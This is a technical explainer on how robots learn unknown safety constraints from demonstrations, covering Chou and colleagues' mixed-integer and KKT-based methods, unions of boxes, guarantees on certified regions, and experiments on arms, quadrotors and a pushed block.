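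The proof fails if anything excludes the true θ. This can happen if a supposed violation is safe, M is too small, or the solver's search range for θ leaves out the true value. The true shape may also lie outside the family, a case the next section covers.

With fewer trajectories, more values of θ are consistent with the data, so the certified regions shrink, but the proof that they are correct still holds. The theorem does not guarantee how large they will be.

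### How a shape reveals states that no trajectory visited

On a grid, the learner can certify only unsafe states within one time step's travel of the boundary. Knowing the shape of the unsafe set removes this limit. If the set is a box and two states are guaranteed unsafe, every state in the box between them is also guaranteed unsafe, however far it is from the boundary. In the previous section's cube, ten cells wide in six dimensions, only 737,856 of the one million cells were learnable, and each needed its own lower-cost trajectory. If the unsafe set is known to be a box, certifying two opposite corner cells is enough to certify all one million.

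Evidence that some states are unsafe can also show that others are safe. In the journal version, Chou and colleagues give an example where the unsafe set is a single interval. Suppose demonstrations visit 0.3 and 0.8, and a lower-cost trajectory visits 0.5 and 0.6. The interval must contain 0.5 or 0.6 but can't contain 0.3 or 0.8, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.8. All states below 0.3 or above 0.8 are therefore safe, even though no demonstration visited them.

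The lower-cost trajectories don't enlarge the guaranteed safe region when the safe set is the box. That region is still the tightest box around the demonstrations, as it was with safe data alone, because any trajectory that leaves the true box also leaves the tightest one. The lower-cost trajectories only show how far the safe set could extend.

In the journal version, Chou and colleagues measured the benefit of knowing the shape by repeating the grid experiment with the U-shaped obstacle, assuming that the obstacle was a union of three boxes. They recovered it exactly from six of the original eleven demonstrations. The program used 125 lower-cost trajectories instead of 300,000 and took 27 seconds to solve instead of three minutes.

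### The arm, the quadrotor and the pushed block

The 2019 paper tests the method on three systems. In the table, a segment is the part of a demonstration that the sampler varied while keeping the rest of the demonstration fixed. The solving time is the time to find one consistent θ.

| Task | Unknown set | Demonstrations | Lower-cost trajectories sampled | Sampling time | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
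| Arm, computed demonstrations | 6D safe box | 7 | 250,000 per segment | 12.5 min | 2 s |
| Arm, human demonstrations | 6D safe box | 5 | 250,000 per segment | 9 min | 2 s |
| Quadrotor | 3D safe box | 2 | 10,000 per segment | 8.5 min | 12 s |
| Pushed block | 2D unsafe box | 2 | 1,000 per demonstration | 2 h per demonstration | 1 s |

**The arm with optimal demonstrations.** This is the cup-carrying arm from the opening example, a Kuka iiwa. Two of the three angles that describe its hand's orientation must stay within 1.5 degrees of level (3 degrees in the journal version), and the third may take any value. A grid with 20 cells per axis couldn't represent limits this narrow, because each cell would be 18 degrees wide.

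An optimiser computed seven demonstrations that kept the joint movements as small as possible. Without the position limits, the best path is an arc that leaves the permitted box. The limits keep the demonstrations inside the box, which raises their cost, so the sampler can find lower-cost trajectories.

In Chou and colleagues' plots, the guaranteed safe region matched the true box after seven demonstrations, and the guaranteed unsafe region covered nearly everything outside it. Every certified pose was classified correctly, as the theorem requires. The guaranteed safe region is the tightest box around the demonstrations, so to match the true box, the seven motions together must have reached all twelve limits.

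A person wearing a virtual-reality headset dragged a simulated arm from start to goal five times. As they had with the human drivers, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as a certain violation if its cost was less than 0.9 times the demonstration's, but this time they discarded the rest. These labels are guaranteed to be correct if the person's cost is at most about 11% above the optimum, but nobody knew whether it was. They also added slack variables and reduced each continuous recording to ten time steps.

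With the first four demonstrations, the learner certified some safe poses as unsafe because it inferred limits on the angle that may take any value. In the fifth demonstration, the hand turned almost as far as that angle can go in both directions, which showed that those poses were safe and removed most of the error. The final safe region stayed inside the true one and matched it closely.

Chou and colleagues attribute the error to the uncertain cost bound and the reduction to ten time steps. Their error bound for continuous recordings is the grid bound without the term for cell size. The guaranteed safe region is more robust, because the tightest box around the demonstrations always explains at least as many supposed violations as any larger box. False violations therefore can't make the learner certify an unsafe pose as safe.

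The quadrotor must fly around an obstacle while keeping each of its three angular velocities between −0.006 and 0.006. The learner knows about the obstacle but not the velocity limits. The solver initially searched for each limit between −π/2 and π/2. A three-dimensional grid over that range would need about 18 million cells even if each cell were as large as the whole safe box.

Two demonstrations of 25 time steps each were enough to recover the box exactly. Together, they must have reached all six limits. Sampling was harder than for the arm because the quadrotor's dynamics let it follow fewer of the alternative paths, but assuming a box made up for having less data.

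In the last task, a simulated robot arm pushes a block across a table, and the centre of the block must stay out of an unknown rectangle. Chou and colleagues had no equations for how the block moves, so they ran every candidate sequence of controls through the simulator, which took about two hours for each demonstration. The experiment worked without explicit dynamics, although *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* describes the 2019 method as relying heavily on them.

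The arm can move the block only by pushing it, so the sampler couldn't change one position and leave the others fixed. Each lower-cost trajectory was a full run of 40 time steps, any of which might have been the unsafe one. A grid-based method could certify almost nothing from trajectories this ambiguous. Here a single rectangle has to touch every lower-cost trajectory and miss every recorded point of both demonstrations, so few rectangles fit. The certified regions matched the true ones well and contained no mistakes, although the demonstrations were made by hand and weren't exactly optimal.

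### What the accuracy scores measure

In each experiment, Chou and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same safe and unsafe trajectories and tested how well it classified individual states. They trained it ten times from different random starting weights. On the arm, it was less accurate than their method, and its accuracy rose and fell as they added demonstrations. It did better with the human demonstrations than with the computed ones, and worse on the quadrotor, where the sampler found fewer unsafe trajectories.

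The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the scores measure different things. The 2019 method's score is the share of its certified volume that is correct, so a method that certified one safe state and left the rest undecided would score 100%. The network's score is the share of truly safe (or truly unsafe) test states that it labelled correctly, and it had to label every test state. Second, all the test states came from regions that the 2019 method had certified, so the scores don't measure how either would perform on undecided states. The paper separately reports coverage, which is a better measure of how much the 2019 method learned.

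The second weakness is that the network wasn't given the information that the unknown set was a box. The experiments show that a correct assumption about shape helps a lot when data is scarce, but they don't show that the mixed-integer program is the best way to use it. For the safe boxes, drawing the tightest box around the demonstrations would have given the same guaranteed safe region without any sampling, so the program was needed only to certify what was unsafe.

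### Chosen demonstrations and undecided states

Random tasks would be less informative than the ones Chou and colleagues chose, because they would often keep the arm away from its limits, and a motion that the constraint doesn't affect produces no violations. The figures of seven, five and two demonstrations therefore show how little data can be enough when someone who knows the constraint picks the tasks. In practice nobody knows the constraint beforehand, so the learner needs another way to choose tasks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automatically selects starts and goals that are likely to make the demonstrator move along the boundary.

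When the demonstrations are less informative, the guaranteed safe region can be tiny or split into separate pieces, in which case no guaranteed safe plan exists. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) address this in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* by assigning probabilities to the consistent values of θ and looking for plans that are safe with a chosen probability. If every t between 0.50 and 0.62 is equally likely, a state at 0.56 has a 50% chance of being safe. The robot then updates the probabilities with what it observes on the way. This makes more tasks possible, but the 50% figure depends on assuming that all values of t are equally likely, which nothing in the demonstrations supports.

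In the later *DEMONSTRATE*, Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the feasibility problem without certifying regions, for a seven-joint arm that follows instructions in ordinary language. They learn the cost from demonstrations that the constraint didn't affect, then simulate random controls and label any trajectory with a lower cost than a constrained demonstration as a violation. An error in the learned cost could therefore lead them to label a safe trajectory as a violation. The solver returns one consistent shape, which the planner uses. In 50 simulated runs of each of four tasks, the arm collided in 0%, 4%, 8% and 10% of runs. They don't separate collisions caused by a wrong constraint from other collisions.

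### The cost of adding data

The size of the program now depends on the amount of data rather than the number of dimensions, because every lower-cost trajectory adds its own switches. A trajectory in the pushing task has 40 states and needs up to 40 switches. For the arm, each new pose needs up to twelve, one for each face of the box. The journal version reports that the arm program used 15,000 trajectories, which could require 180,000 switches even if each trajectory added only one new pose.

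That program still took only a second or two to solve, possibly because most of the switches are easy to determine. If a pose lies within the demonstrated range in some coordinate, it can't violate either limit on that coordinate, so those two switches must be off. Harder cases can take far longer, because a mixed-integer program's worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of switches.

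Chou and colleagues kept the programs manageable by discarding most of the samples. For the arm, they drew 250,000 trajectories for each segment and kept 500. Discarding trajectories that do violate the constraint can't make a certification wrong, but it can leave more states undecided, since the discarded trajectories may include the ones that passed closest to the limit. They list the growth in integer variables as a shortcoming and propose future work on learning constraints without sampling so many unsafe trajectories.

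## An unknown shape: adding boxes until the data fit

The safe poses of the arm formed a box, and the learner was given that shape in advance. Often, though, the shape of an unsafe set isn't known beforehand. A wall with a doorway, for example, isn't a box, but a few boxes side by side would describe it. In the same 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues' learner starts with one box and adds another whenever the current number can't explain the data.

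The method works with any simple shape that has a known parameterisation. Chou and colleagues chose boxes with sides parallel to the axes because enough of them can approximate any open set (one that excludes its own boundary), and because unions of boxes are easy to encode in the mixed-integer program.

### The growth rule

Suppose the true unsafe set is a union of N* boxes, where N* is the smallest number that describes it. The learner doesn't know N* and proceeds as follows:

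1. Sample lower-cost trajectories from the demonstrations, as before.
2. Set N = 1.
3. Look for a union of N boxes that avoids every demonstration state and contains at least one state of every lower-cost trajectory.
4. If no such union exists, add 1 to N and return to step 3.
5. Otherwise, stop. Keep N fixed and find the guaranteed safe and unsafe states by forcing the opposite label, as in the previous section.

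The final N is a lower bound on N*, because N* boxes always fit correct data. New data never lower it, because if no two boxes fit the earlier observations, no two boxes fit the larger set either.

If the data are correct and boxes can be arbitrarily small, the procedure always stops. Every lower-cost trajectory contains a truly unsafe state that no demonstration visited, so a small enough box around that state rules out the trajectory without covering any demonstrated state. The learner never needs more boxes than there are lower-cost trajectories.

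Each added box makes the program larger, because each demonstration state needs one switch per face of each box. Six boxes in two dimensions take 24 switches per state. Extra boxes also create duplicate solutions, since swapping the labels of two boxes leaves their union unchanged. A solution with six different boxes appears 720 times, once for each ordering of the labels, and the solver may waste time ruling out copies of the same shape.

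The growth rule also assumes that every failure to fit means the shape is too simple, so the learner may add a box to explain a false violation produced by an inefficient demonstration. The slack variables from the previous section don't solve this problem, because they let the solver discard any trajectory that one box can't explain. Step 3 would then never fail, and the learner would never add a second box unless it had another rule for how many discarded trajectories justify one. Chou and colleagues tested the growth rule only on computed demonstrations, so their results don't show how well it works when demonstrations contain human error.

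### One interval or two

In one dimension, a box is an interval. Suppose the true unsafe set is two intervals, 1 to 3 and 6 to 8. The learner first finds that 2 and 7 are unsafe, using lower-cost trajectories that each differ from a demonstration at a single state. A later demonstration passes through 5, and the learner then finds from other lower-cost trajectories that 2.8 and 6.1 are unsafe.

| Observations so far | Intervals needed | Guaranteed unsafe | Correct? |
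|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 unsafe | 1 | everything from 2 to 7 | no: the states between 3 and 6 are safe |
| also 5 safe | 2 | only 2 and 7 | yes |
| also 2.8 and 6.1 unsafe | 2 | 2 to 2.8, and 6.1 to 7 | yes |

At first, a single interval fits the data. Every interval that contains 2 and 7 also contains 5, so the learner wrongly marks 5 as guaranteed unsafe. Once a demonstration passes through 5, no single interval fits, and the learner needs two, one containing 2 and the other containing 7. Each could be as small as a single point, so only 2 and 7 remain guaranteed unsafe.

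With a fixed shape, new data can only enlarge the guaranteed regions, because the data only remove candidates. Adding a box also adds candidates, so the learner may have to withdraw earlier guarantees. A planner that uses this method must therefore recheck its old plans whenever the number of boxes changes.

### Too many boxes

Chou and colleagues prove that using more boxes than necessary keeps the method conservative. The argument has four steps:

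1. Suppose the learner uses more than N* boxes.
2. If the extra boxes are empty, or copies of the others, the union can still equal the true unsafe set.
3. The true set is therefore one of the consistent candidates, which makes the guarantees correct, as with a known shape.
4. Every candidate that was available with N* boxes is still available, along with new ones. A label now has to hold for more candidates, so the guaranteed regions either stay the same or shrink.

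Chou and colleagues warn that the regions may become small. A single extra box can reduce the guaranteed safe region to only the states that demonstrations visited. If N boxes are enough to fit the data and the learner uses N + 1, it can put the extra one tightly around any unvisited state without contradicting any observation, so that state might be unsafe. The grid method has the same limitation.

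This argument fails if the boxes have a minimum size. Suppose we know that every unsafe interval is at least 2 units long, and demonstrations have visited 4 and 5. Any such interval that contains 4.5 must also contain 4 or 5, so 4.5 is guaranteed safe however many intervals there are. In general, a state is safe if every box of the minimum size that contains it also contains a demonstration state. The learner can then use many boxes and still certify that the gaps between nearby demonstration states are safe. This requires knowing that no part of the unsafe set is thinner than the minimum size.

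### Too few boxes

With fewer than N* boxes, the candidates don't include the true set, so a label shared by all of them can be wrong. Chou and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional version of the table's first row. The true set needs two boxes, but the learner uses only one, and two states are known to be unsafe. Every box consistent with the data contains the smallest box around those two states, and part of that smallest box is safe.

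That mistake only makes a robot too cautious, but the opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose, with the same two unsafe intervals, the data show that 0 and 5 are safe and 2 is unsafe. A single unsafe interval fits these data, and it must lie between 0 and 5. The learner therefore certifies every state above 5 as safe, including 7, and a planner that relied on this guarantee could send the robot through the second interval.

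Chou and colleagues also prove a limited guarantee for this case. If the learner adds boxes one at a time and stops as soon as the data fit, every box in every consistent solution touches the true unsafe set. If a box missed the unsafe set completely, the learner could delete it and still explain the data, so it would have stopped earlier with fewer boxes.

However, this proof needs an assumption that the theorem doesn't state. Suppose demonstrations have visited 0 and 5, and the only lower-cost trajectory passes through 2, which is unsafe, and 4, which is safe. A small interval around 4 fits these data but doesn't touch the true unsafe set. Deleting it would leave no state on the trajectory marked unsafe. The proof works if each lower-cost trajectory has only one state that no demonstration visited, because that state must be unsafe and some box must contain it.

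Even when the guarantee holds, it is weak, because a box can touch the unsafe set at one corner and lie almost entirely in safe space. The theorem does not limit how far the box extends.

### Why the data can't show that there are enough boxes

The growth rule finds a lower bound on N*, but the learner's guarantees are only certain to be correct if it has an upper bound. No finite set of demonstrations can provide one. If we add a small obstacle somewhere that no demonstration visited, every demonstration is still safe, and still optimal because the new obstacle only removes alternatives. The same demonstrations could therefore have come from a world with one more obstacle, or many more.

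Chou and colleagues give two replies. The first is that someone may know a loose upper bound on the number of boxes. If an expert is certain that ten boxes are enough, the learner can use ten, and its guarantees are still correct by the theorem on too many boxes. But the guaranteed regions may be small, and without a minimum box size the safe region may not extend beyond the visited states.

Their second reply is that the number of boxes approaches N* as demonstrations cover the space, so the guarantees become correct in the limit. This is reassuring only if there will be many varied demonstrations. The learner also can't tell when it has reached N*, because even if six boxes have been enough for the last ten demonstrations, the next one may require a seventh.

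In their experiments, Chou and colleagues always used the smallest number of boxes that fit the data. This choice gives the largest guaranteed regions, but the learner could not check whether the guarantees were correct.

### The U-shaped obstacle

The first experiment used a two-dimensional, U-shaped unsafe set that three boxes describe exactly, but the learner was not given the number of boxes. The system was a point that could move up to 0.5 units in any direction at each step, and the objective was to minimise the sum of the squared step lengths. An optimiser computed six demonstrations for tasks that Chou and colleagues had chosen to be informative.

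The results followed the same pattern as the one-dimensional example:

- **At the second demonstration,** accuracy fell. The learner was using two boxes, which covered some of the safe space around the U.
- **At the third demonstration,** two boxes no longer fitted, so the learner added a third. Coverage fell because three boxes can fit the data in more ways than two.
- **From then on,** the number of boxes was correct, so the guarantees held and the earlier error disappeared.

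With all six demonstrations, the solver's best-fitting union of boxes matched the U exactly, but the region guaranteed to be unsafe was smaller. Chou and colleagues explain that the step limit and the obstacle's shape make parts of the U impossible to certify as unsafe, so more demonstrations might never fill the gap. The exact match is encouraging, but a planner that used it would be relying on one of many shapes consistent with the demonstrations.

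They repeated the experiment with 35 pairs of start and goal points, drawn at random from a square 4 units wide, excluding points inside the U. Coverage grew more slowly than with the chosen tasks. The 35 motions passed through much of the safe space, so the guaranteed safe region ended up larger than before. But many never came near the obstacle and produced no lower-cost trajectories, so the guaranteed unsafe region ended up smaller. Accuracy barely changed. The solver's best-fitting union still differed somewhat from the true U, but Chou and colleagues expect more demonstrations to close the gap.

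### The diagonal obstacle

Chou and colleagues designed the second experiment to be difficult. The unsafe set was shaped like a capital I turned diagonally, and no finite number of boxes with sides parallel to the axes can match its sloping edges. The point could now move up to 1 unit per step, and every box had to be at least 1.25 units wide and high.

| Demonstrations | Boxes needed to fit the data |
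|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 |

A finite amount of data never needs infinitely many boxes, and here six were enough to fit the four demonstrations. The solver's union of boxes closely resembled the true shape, and Chou and colleagues suggest that more data would improve it. But N* is infinite for this obstacle, so any finite number of boxes is too few. The theorem on conservative guarantees therefore never applies, and the evidence for the method's accuracy here is only experimental.

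The minimum size also affects the result, because it rules out the small boxes that follow a sloping edge most closely. A square with sides of 1.25 fits inside a bar at 45 degrees only if the bar is at least 1.25 × √2 ≈ 1.77 units wide. In a narrower bar, every allowed box would extend into safe space.

The fast binary search used for the arm doesn't work for a union of boxes. Chou and colleagues instead certified cubes around randomly chosen query points, a method that can miss parts of the guaranteed regions.

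The amount of computation was modest in all three tests:

| | U, chosen tasks | U, random tasks | Diagonal I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and goal pairs | 6 | 35 | 4 |
| Lower-cost trajectories sampled per segment | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Trajectories kept per segment | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Trajectories kept in total | 7,800 | 10,100 | 2,000 |
| Sampling time | 15 s per demonstration | 2 min in total | 10 s per demonstration |
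| Solving time | 40 s | 90 s | 15–20 s |

### Comparison with the grid and a neural network

Chou and colleagues ran the grid method on the U with chosen tasks and on the diagonal I. On the U, everything the grid certified was correct, but it certified much less than the boxes did. In the journal version, the grid for a U-shaped obstacle has cells 0.1 units wide, so a square 4 units wide has 1,600 unknowns, compared with twelve for three boxes.

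On the diagonal I, the boxes again covered far more of both the safe and unsafe sets than the grid did. Although the grid's cells are independent, it lost its perfect accuracy on unsafe states because the sloping edges cut through the cells. The diagonal shape is therefore a poor match for both methods.

As in the other tests, Chou and colleagues also trained a neural network, this time with a recurrent layer so that it could process trajectories of different lengths. On the U, it misclassified some of the corners and was less accurate on unsafe states. With random tasks, its accuracy on safe states fell further behind. The test states came from the certified region, which was now larger, so the wider gap doesn't show that the extra demonstrations harmed the network.

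On the diagonal I, the network was about as accurate as the boxes. Chou and colleagues say this is because the network didn't have to build a sloping shape from upright boxes, and because the two-dimensional system made it easy to sample enough unsafe trajectories to cover the unsafe set. Boxes therefore help most when data are scarce and the obstacle is roughly box-shaped. When data are plentiful and boxes fit the obstacle poorly, a more flexible model may do as well, although it can't identify which of its answers are guaranteed.

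### How a badly matched shape scales with dimension

Six boxes were enough for a diagonal obstacle in two dimensions, but a similar obstacle in six dimensions could need far more. The following calculation illustrates this but is not one of the experiments.

Suppose each of n coordinates runs from 0 to 1, and the unsafe set is a very thin slab around the surface where the last coordinate equals the average of the others. In two dimensions, this surface is the diagonal from one corner of a square to the opposite corner. We want to cover the slab with boxes whose sides are all 0.1 long.

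1. Divide each of the first n − 1 coordinates into ten equal parts. This splits the space into 10^(n−1) columns.
2. Within one column, each of those coordinates changes by at most 0.1, so their average also changes by at most 0.1.
3. The surface therefore rises by at most 0.1 within the column, and one box covers it.
4. The total is about 10^(n−1) boxes. (The slab's thickness makes the count approximate.)

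| Dimensions | Cells in a grid of the same width | Boxes that cover the slab | Numbers that describe the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10² = 100 | 10¹ = 10 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| 3 | 10³ = 1,000 | 10² = 100 | 100 × 6 = 600 |
| 6 | 10⁶ = 1,000,000 | 10⁵ = 100,000 | 100,000 × 12 = 1,200,000 |

In six dimensions, describing the boxes takes more unknown numbers than the grid has cells. The fit is still coarse, because the boxes fill a tenth of the space while the slab fills almost none of it. Halving the boxes' sides would halve the excess volume but require 2⁵ = 32 times as many boxes.

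Longer boxes don't help with this slab. It slopes in every coordinate, so a box that is longer in one direction must also be taller or narrower to cover it. If the slab sloped in only two of the six coordinates, each box could run the full length of the other four, and ten boxes would be enough. The number of boxes therefore depends on how many coordinates the boundary combines, and a constraint in a high-dimensional space can still need only a few.

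A simple shape that matches the boundary better would remove the problem. The program in the previous section can also learn the directions of a shape's faces. A slab has two parallel faces, so describing one in six dimensions takes six numbers for the faces' shared direction and two for their positions. If someone suspects that the boundary is flat and tilted, these eight numbers can replace 1.2 million.

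In their later 2020 paper on planning with uncertain constraints, Chou and colleagues note that enough boxes can represent any shape, but that this can be inefficient when boxes match the shape poorly. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses the same rule for adding boxes, with optimality conditions in place of sampled trajectories. Its guarantees have the same weakness when there are too few boxes.

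The learner adds only as many boxes as the data require, so it doesn't need 100,000 at the start. With a few demonstrations in six dimensions, it might stop at a handful. That would be far below N*, so its guarantees could be wrong in either direction. The 2019 experiments don't show how serious these errors would be, because every test with a growing number of boxes was two-dimensional.

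## An uncertain cost: learning constraints from optimality conditions

The methods so far need the exact cost function and a globally optimal demonstration. A driver who goes around the left side of a building, unaware of a shorter route on the right, doesn't meet the second requirement. In their 2020 paper on locally optimal demonstrations, Chou and colleagues relax both requirements. A trajectory is locally optimal if no small change to it lowers the cost without breaking a constraint, so the driver's route only has to be the best one on the left.

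The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are a set of equations and inequalities that every locally optimal trajectory satisfies, under mild regularity conditions. Earlier researchers used them to recover an unknown cost when the constraints were known. Chou and colleagues use them to find the constraint, without sampling any lower-cost trajectories.

### The KKT conditions in one variable

Suppose the arm carrying the cup reaches forward a distance x, and its cost is c(x) = (x − 3)². Without a limit, the arm would stop at 3, where the cost is zero. An unknown limit requires x ≤ θ, and the demonstrator stops at 2. The usual form of the KKT conditions has g ≤ 0 for safe states, the reverse of the earlier sign, so here g(x, θ) = x − θ. There are four conditions:

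- **Primal feasibility**, g(x, θ) ≤ 0. The demonstration obeys the constraint, so 2 − θ ≤ 0 and the limit is at least 2.
- **Non-negative multipliers**, λ ≥ 0. The multiplier λ is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if the limit moved outwards. Loosening a limit can't make the best option worse, so λ is never negative.
- **Complementary slackness**, λ·g(x, θ) = 0. A limit that the demonstrator isn't touching has no effect on the cost. Either λ = 0 or θ = 2.
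- **Stationarity**, ∇c(x) + λ∇g(x, θ) = 0, where ∇ means the slope. Any remaining slope in the cost must be balanced by a constraint. The cost's slope at 2 is −2 and the slope of g is 1, so −2 + λ = 0.

Stationarity gives λ = 2. Since λ isn't zero, complementary slackness requires θ = 2, so the learner has found the limit from one safe demonstration.

If the demonstrator had stopped at 3, λ would be zero and any limit of 3 or more would be consistent with the demonstration. If the demonstrator had stopped at 4, stationarity would give λ = −2. No upper limit is consistent with a negative multiplier, so the learner would have to consider a lower limit or a different cost.

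For a whole trajectory, stationarity is a list of equations, one for each coordinate of each state and control:

**∇c + λₖ∇gₖ + λ∇g + ν∇h = 0**

Here gₖ stands for the known inequality constraints, such as joint limits, and h for the known equations, such as the dynamics. The multipliers ν can have either sign. The known constraints matter because they can explain the same behaviour as the unknown one. If the arm cannot physically extend beyond 2, λₖ can be 2 and λ can be zero, and then every θ of at least 2 is consistent with the behaviour.

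### From conditions to a mixed-integer program

The learner has to find θ and all the multipliers together. Complementary slackness multiplies two of these unknowns, which a linear program can't handle, but it is also an either-or condition. The big-M technique from the robot-arm method therefore applies, with two switches z₁ and z₂ that can each be 0 or 1:

- λ ≤ M·z₁
- θ − 2 ≤ M·z₂
- z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1

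At most one of the switches z₁ and z₂ can be on. If z₁ is off, λ must be zero. If z₂ is off, θ can't exceed 2, and feasibility requires it to be at least 2, so θ must equal 2.

A safe state only has to lie beyond one face of a box-shaped obstacle, so Chou and colleagues add switches that choose a face, and only the chosen face contributes to stationarity. This creates products of a switch and a multiplier, which they rewrite exactly as linear inequalities. The result is a mixed-integer linear program that needs no sampled trajectories. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of demonstrations and also increases with each added box or face. To certify a state, the learner forces the opposite label, as before.

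The rewriting is exact when θ only shifts the faces of the shape. If θ also changes their direction, or the curvature of an ellipse, then the slope ∇g contains θ, and the stationarity condition multiplies θ by λ. Since both can take any value, their product has no exact linear form. Chou and colleagues replace the product with a free variable wherever a demonstration touches the boundary. The relaxed program can still test states, though it can't recover θ. It admits every consistent θ and some inconsistent ones, and these extra candidates can only shrink the certified regions.

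Human demonstrations rarely satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, so for these the program strictly requires only feasibility and correctly signed multipliers, and minimises the total error in stationarity and complementary slackness. Chou and colleagues have no guarantee for this version, because the relation between extra cost and error in the KKT conditions is generally unknown. They report that the certified regions still tend to be conservative in practice.

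A demonstrator can be suboptimal even when the error in the optimality conditions is small. Suppose the true limit is 2, but a cautious demonstrator stops at 1.9. The conditions hold exactly with θ = 1.9 and λ = 2.2, so the error is zero and the learner wrongly certifies 1.95 as unsafe.

### What a locally optimal demonstration reveals

If the family contains the true shape and every demonstration is exactly locally optimal, the true θ satisfies all the KKT conditions, so every certification is correct. Some trajectories satisfy the conditions without being optimal, but this only leaves more candidates for θ.

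Because local optimality is a weaker assumption, each demonstration rules out less. In the earlier two-step example, the robot moved from (0, 0) to (2, 0) through (1, 1), and global optimality implied that every point within 1 unit of (1, 0) was unsafe. Local optimality implies only that something blocks the robot from moving down from (1, 1). A horizontal line with no thickness would be enough to do this, so the learner can't certify any area as unsafe.

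A second demonstration through (1, −1) helps if the learner knows the obstacle is a single box. Two separate lines could explain the two demonstrations, but one box that touches both points must contain everything between them. Chou and colleagues assumed a single box in a two-dimensional test with the same ambiguity and recovered the safe and unsafe sets completely.

They also prove that any unsafe state learnable from locally optimal demonstrations is learnable from globally optimal ones. The proof assumes that the global method has every lower-cost trajectory, which no sampler can collect. In practice, the KKT method can therefore certify more unsafe states, especially when the dynamics make sampling difficult. It also doesn't misclassify the driver's shorter route on the right as a violation.

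### When a preference looks like a constraint

The arm may have stopped at 2 because the demonstrator dislikes stretching. Suppose the cost is (x − 3)² + γx², where the learner doesn't know the weight γ. Stationarity at x = 2 becomes −2 + 4γ + λ = 0, so λ = 2 − 4γ.

If γ = 0, then λ = 2 and there must be a limit at 2. If γ = 0.5, then λ = 0 and the preference alone explains the stop, so the limit could be anywhere from 2 upwards. If both values are possible, the learner can't certify any state as unsafe. But if γ is known to be at most 0.4, then λ is at least 0.4 and the limit must be at 2, even though the exact value of γ is unknown.

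A different task can also separate the two explanations. Suppose the target moves from 3 to 4, and the demonstrator again stops at 2. Stationarity now gives λ = 4 − 4γ. We know from the first demonstration that γ is at most 0.5, so λ is at least 2 and the limit must be at 2. With γ = 0.5 and no limit, the arm would have stopped at about 2.67. This argument holds only if γ is the same in both tasks.

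Chou and colleagues handle an uncertain cost by treating its parameters γ as additional unknowns. The program stays linear if the cost is a weighted sum of known terms. A state is then guaranteed unsafe only if it is unsafe under every consistent combination of cost and constraint. Uncertainty about the cost can therefore only reduce what the method certifies.

The number of unknown weights matters less than the behaviour they allow. Using the demonstrations from the single-box test, Chou and colleagues compared two sets of possible costs:

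- **Two weights, each between −5 and 5.** The method certified nothing. Negative weights reward long paths, so a demonstrator who wanted to maximise path length could have produced the same detours with no obstacle present.
- **Twenty weights, each between 0.001 and 5.** The method recovered the whole constraint. Every permitted cost penalises movement, so none of them can explain a detour without an obstacle.

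The lower bound of 0.001 matters because stationarity fixes weights and multipliers only up to a common scale. If every weight could be zero, every trajectory would be optimal, and no constraint would be needed to explain a detour.

### Tests on a bartender arm and a quadrotor

The learned boundary can be curved if the unknown numbers enter its equation simply. In one two-dimensional test, two demonstrations determined a boundary that was a fourth-degree curve with one unknown number.

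The largest arm experiment used a simulated seven-joint robot bartender. It had to keep a drink level, avoid the bar and a cabinet, and stay out of a box-shaped region around the customer, who might find large sweeping motions aggressive. These rules had 15 unknown limits. A person gave five imperfect demonstrations in virtual reality, and the program took 17.2 seconds to fit them.

The whole arm had to avoid the furniture, so Chou and colleagues checked 18 points on its body at every time step. This made the 2019 sampling program about 18 times larger and limited how many trajectories it could use. The program learned the limits on the hand's orientation fairly well but did not identify the bar top and cabinet as unsafe. The KKT method recovered all the safe and unsafe sets, although the theorem doesn't cover imperfect demonstrations.

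In another test, the hand had to stay outside an ellipse around some glassware. This required the relaxed program, so the learner never recovered the ellipse's equation, but two demonstrations were enough for it to classify states correctly. A planner then tested each state as it searched, taking 0.073 seconds per test, and found two new paths, one in two minutes and the other in six.

The quadrotor experiment combined limits on position, orientation, angular velocity and control effort, which together had 23 unknown numbers. Chou and colleagues describe this as a 23-dimensional constraint, but the position, orientation and angular velocity spaces have only three dimensions each. An optimiser computed six demonstrations. The learner started with one box for the buildings and added a second because no solution existed with one. Solving the final program took 19.4 seconds.

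The KKT learner started with only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each of the six cost weights, while the 2019 method started with the exact cost. The two performed similarly on simple convex limits, such as those on angular velocity. The 2019 method did much worse on the buildings, because the quadrotor's momentum makes it hard to sample trajectories that isolate one unsafe state. Its accuracy also fluctuated as demonstrations were added, because it could attribute a violation to the wrong constraint.

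The KKT method needs equations for the dynamics to calculate slopes, while the 2019 method can use a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* applies the same conditions to a learned model of the dynamics.

In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to video. They track a few points on each object in three dimensions, learn how those points move, and look for limits on distances and orientations. The cost is a weighted sum of the points' squared movements, with unknown weights.

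Tracking errors cause errors in the learned limits. Qiu and colleagues can bound this effect if the cost weights are known and the tracking errors don't change which limits are active. For one distance limit, a combined tracking error r at a measured distance d changes the learned squared distance by at most 2dr + r², plus a term for errors in the learned dynamics. With d = 20 cm and r = 1 cm, 2dr + r² is 41 cm², about a tenth of d² (400 cm²).

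### A belief over every consistent constraint

The guaranteed safe region may be too small to contain any path to the goal. Chou and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on planning with uncertain constraints, therefore find every θ that satisfies the KKT conditions and plan using probabilities over all these values.

They assume that the unsafe set is a union of boxes, and prove that the consistent values of θ then also form a union of boxes, this time in the space of parameters. The algorithm finds these values in three steps:

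1. Find the largest box of parameter values in which every value satisfies the KKT conditions.
2. Record that box and exclude it from the search.
3. Repeat until no consistent value remains.

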